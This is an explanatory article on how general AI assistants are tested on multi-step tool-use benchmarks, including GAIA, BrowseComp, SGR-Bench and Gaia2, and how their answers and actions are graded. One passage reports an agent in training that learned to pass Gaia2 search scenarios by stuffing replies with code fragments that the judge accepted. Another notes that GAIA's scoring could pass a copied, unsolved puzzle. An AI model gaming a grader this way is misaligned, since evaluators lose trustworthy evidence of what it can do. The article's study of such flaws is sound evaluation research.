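# Evaluating general AI assistants on multi-step tool-use tasks

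## What a general AI assistant does and why it is hard to test

A general AI assistant is a computer system that carries out tasks described in ordinary language, such as finding a figure in a public database or adding up a column in a spreadsheet. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Because a language model by itself can only produce text, it has to make a tool call to search the web or open a file. A tool call is a structured request that other software, such as a search engine, browser or file reader, carries out. The software then returns the result to the model as text.

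Researchers call a language model an agent when it works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops. The scaffold, which some authors call a harness, is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and the loop itself. A trajectory is the full record of the agent's steps and the results it received during one attempt at a task.

Researchers compare assistants using benchmarks, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. Each task has a ground truth, which is the answer or end state that the benchmark's makers consider correct. A plain chatbot answers a question, and a grader checks the answer. An agent acts many times before it answers, and each action affects what it sees next, so mistakes can spread and compound, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying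 evals for AI agents*.

### One question, step by step

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 466 questions for general assistants, gives an example of this work. The assistant must find how many patients actually enrolled in a clinical trial of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in people with acne, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The trial ran from January to May 2018.

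The person who wrote the question recorded taking eight steps and eight minutes to answer it, using only a web browser. None of the steps needs medical knowledge. The writer found the institutes' site, searched it for the bacterium and acne, switched to the clinical trials section, opened the matching result, checked its dates, changed to the table view and scrolled down to the enrolment field.

An agent can do the same work in a loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described and named by combining "reasoning" and "acting". The loop consists of thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text in which the model works out what to do next, and it changes nothing in the outside world. An action is a tool call or the final answer, and an observation is whatever comes back. In the paper's notation, the agent at step *t* chooses its next action based on the context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁,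 *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the sequence of all observations and actions so far. Thoughts are also added to the context, so at the eighth step the model can still read a plan it wrote at the first.

With a search engine and a browser, a run on the clinical-trial question could go like this:

1. The agent writes a thought: the figure should be in the institutes' trial registry, so look there for the bacterium and acne. It calls the search engine, and the observation is a page of links.
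2. It opens the registry and enters the same terms. Now the observation is a list of trials.
3. It compares the dates and keeps the trial that ran from January to May 2018.
4. It opens that trial's record and reads the field for actual enrolment.
5. It writes the answer in the form that GAIA's instructions demand, a bare number with no comma and no unit, and stops.

A run like this can go wrong without producing an error message. If the agent picks a different acne trial at step 3, that record also has an enrolment field, so the agent completes the remaining steps as usual and reports the wrong number. When a search returns nothing, the agent can at least react to the missing result.

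Agents in 2022 often failed to recover even from visible problems. Yao's team built theirs on PaLM-540B, a Google language model, and let it search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page and finish with an answer. They then read 50 failed runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In 23% of the failures, the search had returned nothing or nothing useful. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Invented facts caused none of the failures, but they caused 56% of failures when the same model reasoned without tools. With tools, accuracy was slightly lower on HotpotQA (27.4% against 29.4% without them) and higher on a fact-checking set (60.9% against 56.3%).

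*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the reason for ReAct's gains on tasks such as a text-based household game. It found that the gains there came from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test tasks, and that interleaving thoughts with actions contributed nothing. That objection concerns how people prompted models in 2022, but in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) still uses the ReAct loop as the baseline for testing recent models.

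### Why many steps make a task hard

An agent that rarely fails at individual steps can still often fail at long tasks. Suppose each step succeeds independently with probability 0.95, and a task succeeds only if every step does. The agent then completes a ten-step task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and a twenty-step task with probability of about 0.36.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to calculate feasible task length. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of finishing falls to *s* after roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For an even chance of finishing, that gives about 14 steps at *p* = 0.95 and 69 steps at *p* = 0.99. A gain of only four percentage points in single-step accuracy therefore makes the feasible task about five times as long.

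The formula makes two assumptions that don't hold for real agents. It assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever has happened before, and that one mistake makes the whole task fail.

Agents can notice mistakes and repair them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 model with failed runs of a later one, and found the later model markedly better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. Starace looked at attempts on the middle of GAIA's three difficulty levels in which a tool returned an error partway through, and found that between 38% and 57% still ended in the right answer, depending on the scaffold. Tool errors are easier to recover from than mistakes such as opening the wrong acne trial, however, because the agent gets a signal that something went wrong.

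Errors are also correlated. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as new words came in, one per turn. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, and accuracy on individual turns fell over the run. To find out why, the team inserted wrong totals into the history that the models saw. The more wrong totals a history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models were just as prone to this, but models that reason at length before each answer were not, so the effect should be smaller in agents that use them.

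*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law. Some of the evidence in the survey shows runs that either go well or collapse. In one simulation, agents ran a vending-machine business over a very long period. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. An average success rate of 60% could result from this pattern or from small errors spread evenly across all runs.

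An AI agent's failure rate seems to decline as a task goes on, although data on longer tasks seemed for a while to fit a constant rate fairly well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. Ord called the evidence only suggestive, and has since concluded that the failure rate declines. Measurements by Kwa and colleagues also suggest a decline. The tasks that models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time, and a constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter.

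The failure rate per step can decline even if agents do not grow more reliable as they work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that results from a mixed set of tasks cannot separate changes within a task from differences between tasks. If half the tasks carry a 10% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry a 1% risk, the average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After twenty steps, most runs on the risky tasks have failed, and the average risk among the surviving runs is about 2.2%, although no task has become safer. The 60% in the ten-step example is best treated as a baseline for comparison, as it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

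### Simple but tedious tasks

GAIA is meant to test whether an assistant can get many steps right. Before it, benchmark designers usually raised the difficulty by choosing questions that were harder for people. The standard example is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. By 2023 GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on it, compared with 34.5% for people without specialist training and an estimated 89.8% for experts. An assistant could score near expert level on such an exam and still be unable to look up a number in a registry.

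Mialon and colleagues argue against testing assistants with ever harder exams. As questions get more difficult, fewer people can grade the answers, and a language model can grade them only if it is stronger than the model under test. With multiple choice, faulty reasoning can still lead to the right option. They therefore looked for tasks that are conceptually simple for a person, if tedious, but require accurate execution of a long and varied sequence of actions. The answer should be short and easy to check. They compare this to proof of work in cryptography, where a computation takes a lot of effort to perform and almost none to verify.

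Choosing tedious tasks exposed a large gap at the time, when people answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. Much of that gap has closed. In Starace's 2026 runs on the public questions, the best combinations of model and scaffold reached about 85% on the easiest level and 86% on the middle one, so GAIA is now less useful for ranking the strongest systems. Tedious tasks are still worth testing, because people often hand work to an assistant to avoid the tedium.

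### The model, the scaffold and the whole system

When an assistant gives a wrong final answer after a long chain of actions, nobody can tell from the score which part failed. The language model may have reasoned badly, or the browser may have returned a garbled page. Mialon and colleagues concede this, but argue that future models may take over functions that separate tools perform today, so a benchmark should evaluate AI systems as a whole and not depend on one way of building them.

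Readers therefore need to know what a given test measured. The 2026 safety report gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A tester can compare models by keeping the scaffold fixed and swapping the model, or compare scaffolds by keeping the model and changing the software around it. A test of ChatGPT as users find it measures the whole system, and the score doesn't show how much its models contributed.

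The same model can get very different GAIA scores depending on its scaffold and how much reasoning it is allowed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran the benchmark with 14 models and two scaffolds. Its *GAIA Benchmark* page lists Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, at 30.3% with the HAL Generalist Agent scaffold and 57.6% with the other, on the same 165 questions. With HAL Generalist Agent and a larger allowance for reasoning, the model reached 64.9%. Each score comes from a single run, but luck is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Anyone who saw only the 30.3% score would have badly underrated the model.

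Starace's experiment was more controlled, with three attempts per question. On GAIA's middle level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the plain ReAct loop and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Those figures leave out runs spoiled by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the largest gap between scaffolds shrinks from 28 points to 14. The ReAct scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loop. However, the arrangement of the steps matters even when the tools are identical. A third scaffold, which writes a complete plan before it acts, had the same tools as the planner-actor-rater version. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% with it on the easiest questions, clearly below its result with either of the other two scaffolds.

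Using the same scaffold for every model does not fully solve the problem either. Dividing the work into roles helped the Claude models on the middle level, but any benefit for the Google and OpenAI models was too small to distinguish from zero. A ranking of models can therefore depend on the tester's choice of scaffold, and on tasks that need tools, a model may not have a score independent of a scaffold. Chen and colleagues regard separating the model's effect from the scaffold's as the most consequential open measurement problem in the field, and they found no controlled comparison that settles it.

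Anyone who wants to rely on such an assistant therefore needs to know how the benchmark's makers decided whether an attempt passed and how the builders put the system together. Many systems now consist of several agents that exchange messages. In these systems, an agent may see only another agent's report of what was on the registry page, and it has to judge when it can rely on that report.

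## How questions with one short answer are written and graded

An attempt at the clinical-trial question passes if its final answer matches the enrolment figure in GAIA's answer key, regardless of which pages the agent opened. Mialon and colleagues designed all 466 questions to be graded this way, so each has a single correct answer that is a number, a few words or a short list.

The questions are divided into three levels, based on how many steps and tools their writers needed. Level 1 has 146 questions, which should take no more than about five steps and one tool. Level 2 has 245, which take roughly five to ten steps and combine several tools. Level 3 has 75, which can take any number of steps and tools. These limits are loose, since the clinical-trial question counts as Level 1 even though its writer needed eight steps.

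In one Level 2 question, the assistant receives a photograph of a pint of ice cream and has to calculate how far its butterfat content is from the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. One Level 3 question starts from a NASA picture of two astronauts. The assistant has to identify the one who appears smaller, find that person's astronaut group, and work out which member spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was.

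Some questions come with a file, such as a spreadsheet, a PDF, an image or an audio recording. No question requires an assistant to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting, because testing those actions on real websites could spam the sites.

Every attempt begins with the same formatting instructions. The assistant must put its final answer after a fixed label. It should write numbers without commas or units, and text without articles or abbreviations, unless the question specifies otherwise.

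For the validation set, Mialon's team released 166 questions with their answers and the writers' notes, although *GAIA Benchmark* counts 165 in the version that researchers use. The other 300 questions form the test set, and their answers stay private. To get an official score, a developer uploads a file of answers to the GAIA leaderboard, and may include a record of the agent's reasoning.

### Writing and checking a question

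The team wrote a first set of questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators from Surge AI. Each new question needed a source of truth, such as a Wikipedia page or an attached document. The answer could not exist in plain text on the internet or change over time. If a web page was likely to change, the writer often had to specify a date or version in the question. The writers also recorded their answer, the steps they took, the tools they used and the time they needed.

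Two other annotators then answered the question independently. The team kept the question if both reached the writer's answer, or if only one did and the other had simply made a mistake. Otherwise, the team repaired the question if it could and removed it if it couldn't.

Of the 623 questions that went through this check, 68% needed no changes. The share fell from 75% at Level 1 to 47% at Level 3, which suggests it is hard to write a long question with only one defensible answer. If all 466 released questions came from this pool, the team dropped about 157 questions and repaired about 42. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each question took two hours of annotator time, including checks and repairs. That comes to more than 900 hours for the released set.

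### The human score and the first results

GAIA's human score of 92% comes from the same check. The respondents were the annotators who tested the questions. All were based in the United States, and most had a university degree. On average, they needed about 7 minutes for a Level 1 question and 18 minutes for a Level 3 question.

The human score covers only questions that passed the check, which required at least one of the two checkers to agree with the writer. The score therefore could not have fallen below 50%, and a score of 92% means that one of the two checkers made a mistake on about 16% of the questions. The 92% is a good estimate of how often careful people avoid mistakes on questions that people can answer. It probably overstates how well they would do on new, unchecked questions, because it excludes any question that both checkers got wrong.

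The 15% for GPT-4 with plugins was also a favourable estimate, because the researchers had to run the questions by hand in ChatGPT and picked the plugins that seemed most useful for each one. GPT-4 answered 30.3% of Level 1 questions, 9.7% of Level 2 and none of Level 3. AutoGPT, an early agent program that used GPT-4 and chose its own tools, answered 14.4%, 0.4% and none. The researchers also typed the questions into a search engine and looked for the answer on the first page of results. They found it for 7.4% of Level 1 questions and for none of the harder ones, so most of the questions required more than a single search.

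These results are now history, as the best entry on the official leaderboard had reached 93.36% by June 2026.

### How the scoring function works

The official scoring function, which Hugging Face hosts alongside the leaderboard, is a short program that uses no language model. It chooses one of three procedures based on the form of the correct answer:

- **Numbers.** The program deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the assistant's answer and converts what remains to a number. The two numbers must be exactly equal. If the answer contains any other text, the conversion fails and so does the attempt.
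- **Lists.** If the correct answer contains a comma or a semicolon, the program splits both answers at every comma and semicolon. The two lists must have the same length and the same order. The program compares numbers as above. For text it ignores spaces and capital letters, but not punctuation.
- **Other text.** The program deletes all spaces and punctuation from both answers and converts them to lower case. The results must then be identical.

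The invented examples below show what these rules accept and reject.

| Correct answer | Assistant's answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1250.5 | $1,250.50 | Right answer accepted | The program ignores the dollar sign and comma |
| 140 | 140 patients | Right answer rejected | "patients" prevents conversion to a number |
| 15 (a percentage) | $15 | Wrong answer accepted | The program ignores the unit |
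| Lyon, Nice | lyon; nice | Right answer accepted | Commas and semicolons are equivalent |
| Lyon, Nice | Nice, Lyon | Right answer rejected, if the question set no order | The items must match in sequence |
| Saint Louis | St. Louis | Right answer rejected | The program does not recognise abbreviations |
| re-sign | resign | Wrong answer accepted | The program ignores the hyphen |

Some of the rejections are fair, because GAIA's instructions forbid units and abbreviations. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that graders allow for equivalent wording and redundant words, but it treats a breach of an explicit format rule as a true failure. An assistant that adds "patients" to a number has failed to follow an instruction, even though a person would have understood the answer.

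That defence does not cover the astronaut question, a sample in GAIA's paper. The answer must be a surname, a semicolon and the number of minutes, with commas as thousands separators, but the correct answer in the paper has no comma in the number. If an assistant follows the instruction and writes "Smith; 1,234", the program splits this into three items, finds only two in the correct answer and rejects it. An assistant that ignored the instruction and wrote "Smith; 1234" would pass if the name and number were right.

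Loose matching has also affected a real validation question, in which the assistant has to find where the spaces belong in a run of letters. Hugging Face user amedhat pointed out in *Mistake in gaia's scoring function* that the program deletes all spaces before it compares the answers. An assistant could therefore pass by copying the unsolved puzzle into its answer. A member of the GAIA team first replied that the matching rule was not a problem for the questions in the set, then conceded that the team had missed this one.

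These cases don't show how much the matching rules change GAIA scores overall. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues found that faults in string matching, among other things, inflated scores by 5.2% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. They also cite an analysis in which unstated assumptions about answer formats lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

Researchers don't always use the official program. *BrowseMaster* (2025), a paper on a web-browsing system, reports GAIA results that GPT-4o graded. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge. It would probably accept "140 patients" and "St. Louis", so its scores are not strictly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

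### Wrong and outdated answers

Even a perfect matching rule grades answers incorrectly if the answer key is wrong. Users of GAIA have long suspected errors in its answer key, and five threads on the dataset's Hugging Face discussion page have titles reporting wrong answers in the validation set.

In *GAIA-Verified*, the most complete check of the validation set, anivenu (2026) judged 27 of the 165 questions (16.4%) to be defective. Nine had wrong recorded answers, which anivenu corrected. The other 18 could not be fixed, so anivenu removed them. One person did this work, but the evidence for each verdict is public, so other researchers can check it.

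Most of the defects were not careless mistakes by the annotators. In many cases the recorded answer had been right, but a website had since deleted the page or a database had recalculated its figures. In others, a literal reading of the question gave a different answer from the one its writer intended. Two recorded answers included an article such as "the", although GAIA's instructions forbid articles. The scoring program does not remove articles, so an assistant that followed the instructions could not pass those two questions.

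On the original validation set, an assistant that always gave the true answer would fail the nine questions with wrong keys and score at most 94.5%. If it also failed the 18 questions that anivenu removed, it would score 83.6%. Differences between systems near the top of this range may reflect errors in the answer key more than ability. The audit did not cover the 300 test questions, whose error rate could be higher or lower.

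GAIA's error rate doesn't seem unusual. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major problems in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of those that test agents and tool use. These rates are probably somewhat too high, since human reviewers fully confirmed only 73% of a sample of 56 major problems. In mathematics and science, where fixed rules usually decide whether an answer is right, about two-thirds of the major problems came from the task's wording. The GAIA audit also found more problems caused by wording than by plain annotator error.

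Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to decay and suggested removing broken questions every year. Short answers are easy to grade, but someone has to keep checking that they are still correct, which would add to the two hours each question initially took.

### BrowseComp: questions written backwards

GAIA's writers had to make sure a person could answer each question in a reasonable time. OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions released in 2025 to test how well agents find obscure information on the web.

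According to *LakeQA* (2026), a BrowseComp question writer chose a known fact as the answer, then added conditions to the question until only that fact satisfied them all. The writer then ran up to five simple searches to confirm that none revealed the answer. The models of the time, including GPT-4 and OpenAI's deep research agent, also had to fail to answer the question. If another person found the answer within ten minutes, the writer had to make the question harder.

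Such questions are hard to answer but easy to check. Suppose the answer is one of a million scientists, and the question gives four facts about the person, each true of one scientist in a hundred. A grader can check a proposed name by looking up the four facts. But an agent that starts from the first fact has 10,000 candidates, and there may be no list of them. It has to guess which fact is easiest to search for, then use the others to narrow the results.

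The same case shows a weakness of working backwards, which is that the writer knows the chosen scientist fits the description but not whether anyone else does. With three independent facts, about one other scientist out of the million would fit by chance. With four, the expected number falls to 0.01. But real facts are rarely independent. A chemist who has won a chemistry prize is also likely to have worked in a chemistry department, so adding the department to the description rules out few people. An agent could find a second person who fits every condition and be marked wrong because the answer key contains a different name.

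People do far worse on BrowseComp than on GAIA. In OpenAI's own test, people solved only about 29% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, used BrowseComp to screen its question writers. Candidates had to search for at least two hours before giving up, and needed only two correct answers out of ten to qualify. A model that beats people on BrowseComp has searched more persistently than they did, but it may still make mistakes that most people would avoid on GAIA's simpler questions.

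Models have improved quickly on questions that writers chose because earlier models couldn't answer them. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using search tools, answered about 70% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Running the full set costs too much for many university groups, so *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) used only 120 of its questions. *BrowseMaster* used a random sample of 200 and graded the answers with a small language model trained for that purpose.

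### Successors from 2026

*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) extends BrowseComp's method to other languages and media. Native or highly proficient speakers wrote its 423 questions in 13 languages instead of translating them from English. About 64% need evidence other than plain text, such as a video, a scanned book or a map.

One German question starts with a video in which someone plays a truck-driving game and comments on a speed-limit sign. The agent has to find the video, identify the real street the game depicts and find a bank a few metres away. It then has to find the bank's 2010 remuneration report and work out which part of the business had the second-highest operating profit.

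The team tried to eliminate accidental matches by having a second annotator look for other entities that satisfied the question. This annotator could ask the writer to add a "fingerprint", a detail that confirms an answer without making it easier to find. For example, if several books fit the clues, the question might add that the right one has exactly 13 illustrations of cats. This detail wouldn't help an agent find the book with a search engine, but the agent could check it after opening the book.

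They also gave the questions to seven models with no internet access. They removed 54 questions that at least two models answered correctly, and another 23 that only one model answered correctly but whose answers were too specific to be lucky guesses.

The best result was 31.68%, from Gemini 3.7 Flash with Google's built-in search. All five models that the team tested with built-in search failed on the same 58% of the questions. When the team replaced the built-in search with a service called Exa, Gemini 3.7 Flash fell to 22.22% and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 19.15% to 26.71%, which reversed their order.

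In a sample of 30 questions in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, people answered 15 and Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 13. Only eight questions were answered by both, so people and the model seem to have difficulty with different things. The sample is too small to show which is better, especially as the participants could give up after an hour.

*SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can get the right data from a website after finding it. Many public databases show the relevant figures only after a visitor sets the correct filters, such as a reporting period or a region. The benchmark has 100 tasks based on 12 public data sources, including scholarly archives and official statistics. The question does not name the website, so the agent has to find it, set the filters and return a table with specified columns and row order. The tables have between 2 and 44 rows, with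 a median of four.

A table allows for partial credit, which GAIA's scoring does not. Li and colleagues first standardise details such as date formats and capital letters according to rules that reviewers wrote for each task. A program then calculates an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of the agent's entries that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of the correct entries that the agent found):

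F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

They calculate this once for individual cells and once for whole rows, where a row counts as correct only if every cell in it is correct. Suppose the correct table has four rows of three cells, and an agent returns a table of the same size with one wrong figure in each of two rows. Ten of the 12 cells are correct, for a cell score of 83%, but only two of the four rows are fully correct, for a row score of 50%.

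GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 66.18% for cells and 43.37% for rows. The team also examined 156 failed runs. In 37.2% of them, the agent had drifted away from the right part of the database, and in 27.6% it had applied the wrong criterion. Only 10.3% failed while putting the final answer together. Most of these agents had reached a relevant source. An assistant might similarly find the trial registry but open the wrong acne trial. The cells the agents copied often looked plausible, so a user would have trouble noticing the errors.

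The absolute scores are less informative than the gap between cells and rows, because the team selected tasks partly by how a search-enabled model performed on them. It dropped tasks that the model solved reliably and tasks on which the model made no meaningful progress.

### What a short answer leaves out

A right answer can come from a faulty process. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 written solutions by language models, with physicists and other models checking each step. Of the 154 solutions that reached the correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a genuine error along the way, and a grader that checked only final answers would have passed them all. These were reasoning problems rather than web searches, and the errors were often hard to agree on, so the research team had to settle the label itself in 16 of the 24 cases.

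On search benchmarks, an agent may also know the answer before it starts. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on BrowseComp with all tools switched off. The strongest, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Leaked answers could explain some of this, but so could broad general knowledge. With tools available, a model may recall a likely answer and use the web only to confirm it.

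The team also tested models when confirmation was impossible, by having them search a fixed collection of documents from which it had removed everything that supported the correct answer. MiniMax M2.5 scored 8.0%, far below its score without search. The misleading documents apparently led the model away from well-founded guesses that a careful researcher would have kept after finding nothing useful.

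LiveBrowseComp tries to keep models from answering from memory by asking 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, even though people needed similar effort for both. Whether an assistant remembered an answer or found it matters little to someone who only wants the answer, but a BrowseComp score can badly mislead someone who wants to know how well the assistant will handle last week's news.

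Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA does not grade the steps leading to an answer. They explain that different steps can lead to the same answer and that there is no simple way to score them. They preferred a test that is quick to run, factual and free of the biases of an LLM judge. They suggest that people or models could grade the steps later, since a judge who has the correct answer can check a solution faster than they could find one.

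That reply is fairly convincing for questions that have only one answer. The official program costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer the same grade. When researchers use an LLM judge instead, it has little room for error because the answers are short. Aji and colleagues let each model grade its own answers, which could bias the scores, but average scores changed by at most 0.80 percentage points when they tried other judges. SGR-Bench also shows that a program can grade a longer answer if the task specifies the answer's structure in advance. A wrong or outdated answer key is a greater threat to these tests, and adding a judge would not fix it.

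The reply is weaker against the other half of the objection, that many requests have no single answer. People often ask an assistant vague questions, and Mialon and colleagues accept that a good assistant would respond by citing its sources or choosing the most trustworthy one. GAIA's question writers had to remove that vagueness, and some of their questions contain so many details that they sound unnatural. All of GAIA's questions are in English. A high score is good evidence that an assistant can find and combine facts when someone has specified exactly what to look for, but weak evidence that it can compare holiday plans, write a useful report or change a booking without cancelling another by mistake.

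## How actions and open-ended work are graded

Graders cannot use an answer key to grade a changed booking or a holiday plan. When someone asks an assistant to move a dental appointment, graders have to check the calendar itself, because the assistant may say "done" without moving the appointment, or may also change something it should have left alone. A holiday plan is difficult to grade because two plans with nothing in common can both be good.

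For tasks that change something, benchmark designers can compare the agent's actions with a record of the correct ones. For open-ended requests, they can list in advance the conditions any acceptable result must meet, then check each result against them. Both methods usually need an LLM judge for at least part of the grading.

### Gaia2: a simulated phone with a running clock

GAIA leaves out tasks that would post or book something on a real website. Mialon and others at Meta later built a simulation in which agents can take such actions without affecting anyone. *ARE* (2025) introduced the software platform, and *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark that runs on it.

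Gaia2 simulates a phone with 12 apps, including email, calendar, contacts, shopping and cabs, which together offer 101 tools. Each of the phone's ten versions belongs to an invented person and holds between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens of content (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Unlike the live web, the simulation produces the same events whenever it starts from the same state.

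Unlike most benchmarks, Gaia2 has an environment that keeps changing while the model decides what to do, so a friend may reply or a driver may cancel before the agent has chosen its next action. The agent receives notifications of some events, such as new emails, and can look for others itself. If it has nothing to do, it can call a waiting tool that moves the simulation forward to the next event, so a scenario that spans hours can finish in minutes.

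Annotators wrote 800 scenarios, 160 for each of five abilities. Another 320 come from altering 160 of these in two ways. One version adds random tool failures and distractions such as spam, and the other replaces apps with agents that the main agent has to message.

### How the verifier checks an agent's actions

For each scenario, annotators record the shortest sequence of changes that completes the task and note which changes depend on others. A program called the verifier compares the agent's actions with this record.

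The verifier ignores actions that only read information, such as searching emails, because many ways of looking around can lead to the same correct action. It checks every action that changes something, and it counts messages to the user among these. The checks are:

1. **Completeness.** The verifier counts how often the agent used each tool that changes something. The counts must equal those in the record, so one missing or extra action fails the attempt.
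2. **Arguments.** It pairs each recorded action with one of the agent's. Details such as the identifier of an email must match exactly. For flexible text, such as the body of a message, an LLM judge decides whether the two versions are equivalent.
3. **Order.** An action must come after any action it depends on. Independent actions can come in any order.
4. **Timing.** If the record specifies a delay of more than one second, the agent may act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

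In an example from *ARE*, the user wants the agent to ask their mother for the family's streaming password. The agent messages her in the Chats app and tells the user it has done so. The simulation pauses while the verifier checks these two actions.

The user then asks the agent to pass the password on to their father as soon as it arrives. The agent looks for a reply in Chats, but the mother answers by email. When the notification appears, the agent stops searching, reads the email, sends the password to the father and reports back.

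The verifier does not penalize the agent for the fruitless search in Chats. It checks for the message to the father and the report to the user. The message's recipient must match exactly, while the judge assesses the wording and should reject a message that lacks the password. Gaia2's annotators record an "immediate" action as having a two-second delay. Under that convention, the agent would have 27 seconds from the email's arrival to send the password.

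An agent can also fail in ways that most users would forgive. If it sends the father a message with a typo and then a correction, it fails because it has sent one message too many. If it uses the Messages app when the record shows Chats, it fails because the verifier accepts only the recorded app. Scenario writers are supposed to prevent this by making the user's preferences clear.

Making everything clear limits what the ambiguity scenarios can test. In one, the agent must book a yoga session at the same time on six consecutive days, with an explicit instruction to ask the user if there are conflicts. Gaia2 requires such an instruction because users differ in how often they want an assistant to interrupt them. This tests whether an agent notices a conflict, but not whether it can judge for itself when to ask.

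### How far the verifier can be trusted

Froger's team tested the verifier on 450 trajectories that people had labelled as successes or failures. It agreed with the human label 98% of the time. An LLM judge that received all the actions and criteria in a single prompt agreed only 72% of the time, although both used Llama 3.3 70B. The judge was too lenient, and only 53% of the attempts it passed were real successes, compared with 99% for the verifier. Changing the verifier's model mattered much less, as agreement was 96% with either Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7.

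Percentages like these can flatter a grader, because two graders will sometimes agree by chance. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases the graders agree on, and *p*ₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each passes an attempt. If two graders each pass half the attempts, they would agree on 50% by chance, so agreement on 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. For the 450 trajectories, the kappa calculated from the published figures is about 0.95 for the verifier and 0.43 for the judge on its own.

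In *OmnilingualGaia2*, another team at Meta (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) later translated part of the benchmark into ten languages, compared the verifier with human labels again and found lower agreement. In English, kappa was 0.71 to 0.73 over all the runs, but at least 0.93 on the runs where the LLM judge contributed to the verdict. Most of the disagreement must therefore have come from runs that the fixed rules decided. Linguists who read individual runs found that the verifier fails agents that make a harmless mistake, correct it and reach the right end state, which is probably one reason for the disagreement.

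Froger's team regards this strictness as an advantage. Checking each action distinguishes an agent that puts an event in the wrong place and then fixes it from one that gets it right the first time, which may matter for safety. Since some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person, this is a good reason to record them but a weaker reason to count every corrected mistake as a failure. Doing so makes the score understate how often users end up with what they asked for.

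Agents can also learn to exploit the judge. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier to reward an agent during training, the agent learned to pass search scenarios without answering them. It filled its replies with increasingly complex fragments of code, and the judge accepted these replies. Adding a check on the style of the reply stopped this. High agreement on ordinary runs therefore doesn't guarantee that a verifier will remain accurate on an agent trained against it.

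Testing in other languages introduces further errors. The original judge's instructions contained only English examples, so it could reject a correct message in another language. After Caciolai and colleagues rewrote the instructions, kappa on the runs that involved the judge ranged from 0.886 in Turkish to 0.971 in Mandarin. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower in other languages than in English, and they attributed 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to translation mistakes and 10% to the verifier. In the Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions of one task, a search for events with "titles" beginning with a certain word was mistranslated as a search for job titles.

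### Gaia2 scores since 2025

The table compares the best model at Gaia2's launch with a newer one. The second column of scores uses a more generous measure and a different scaffold, so the gains are smaller than they look.

| Ability | Example | GPT-5 (high), 2025, average of three attempts | Claude Opus 4.7, 2026, at least one success in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Find the city where most of the user's friends live | 79.6% | 95.6% |
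| Execution | Add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or under | 69.2% | 88.1% |
| Ambiguity | Schedule yoga sessions and ask about conflicts | 51.9% | 71.6% |
| Adaptability | Arrange a property viewing, then change it if a friend suggests another time | 40.4% | 75.6% |
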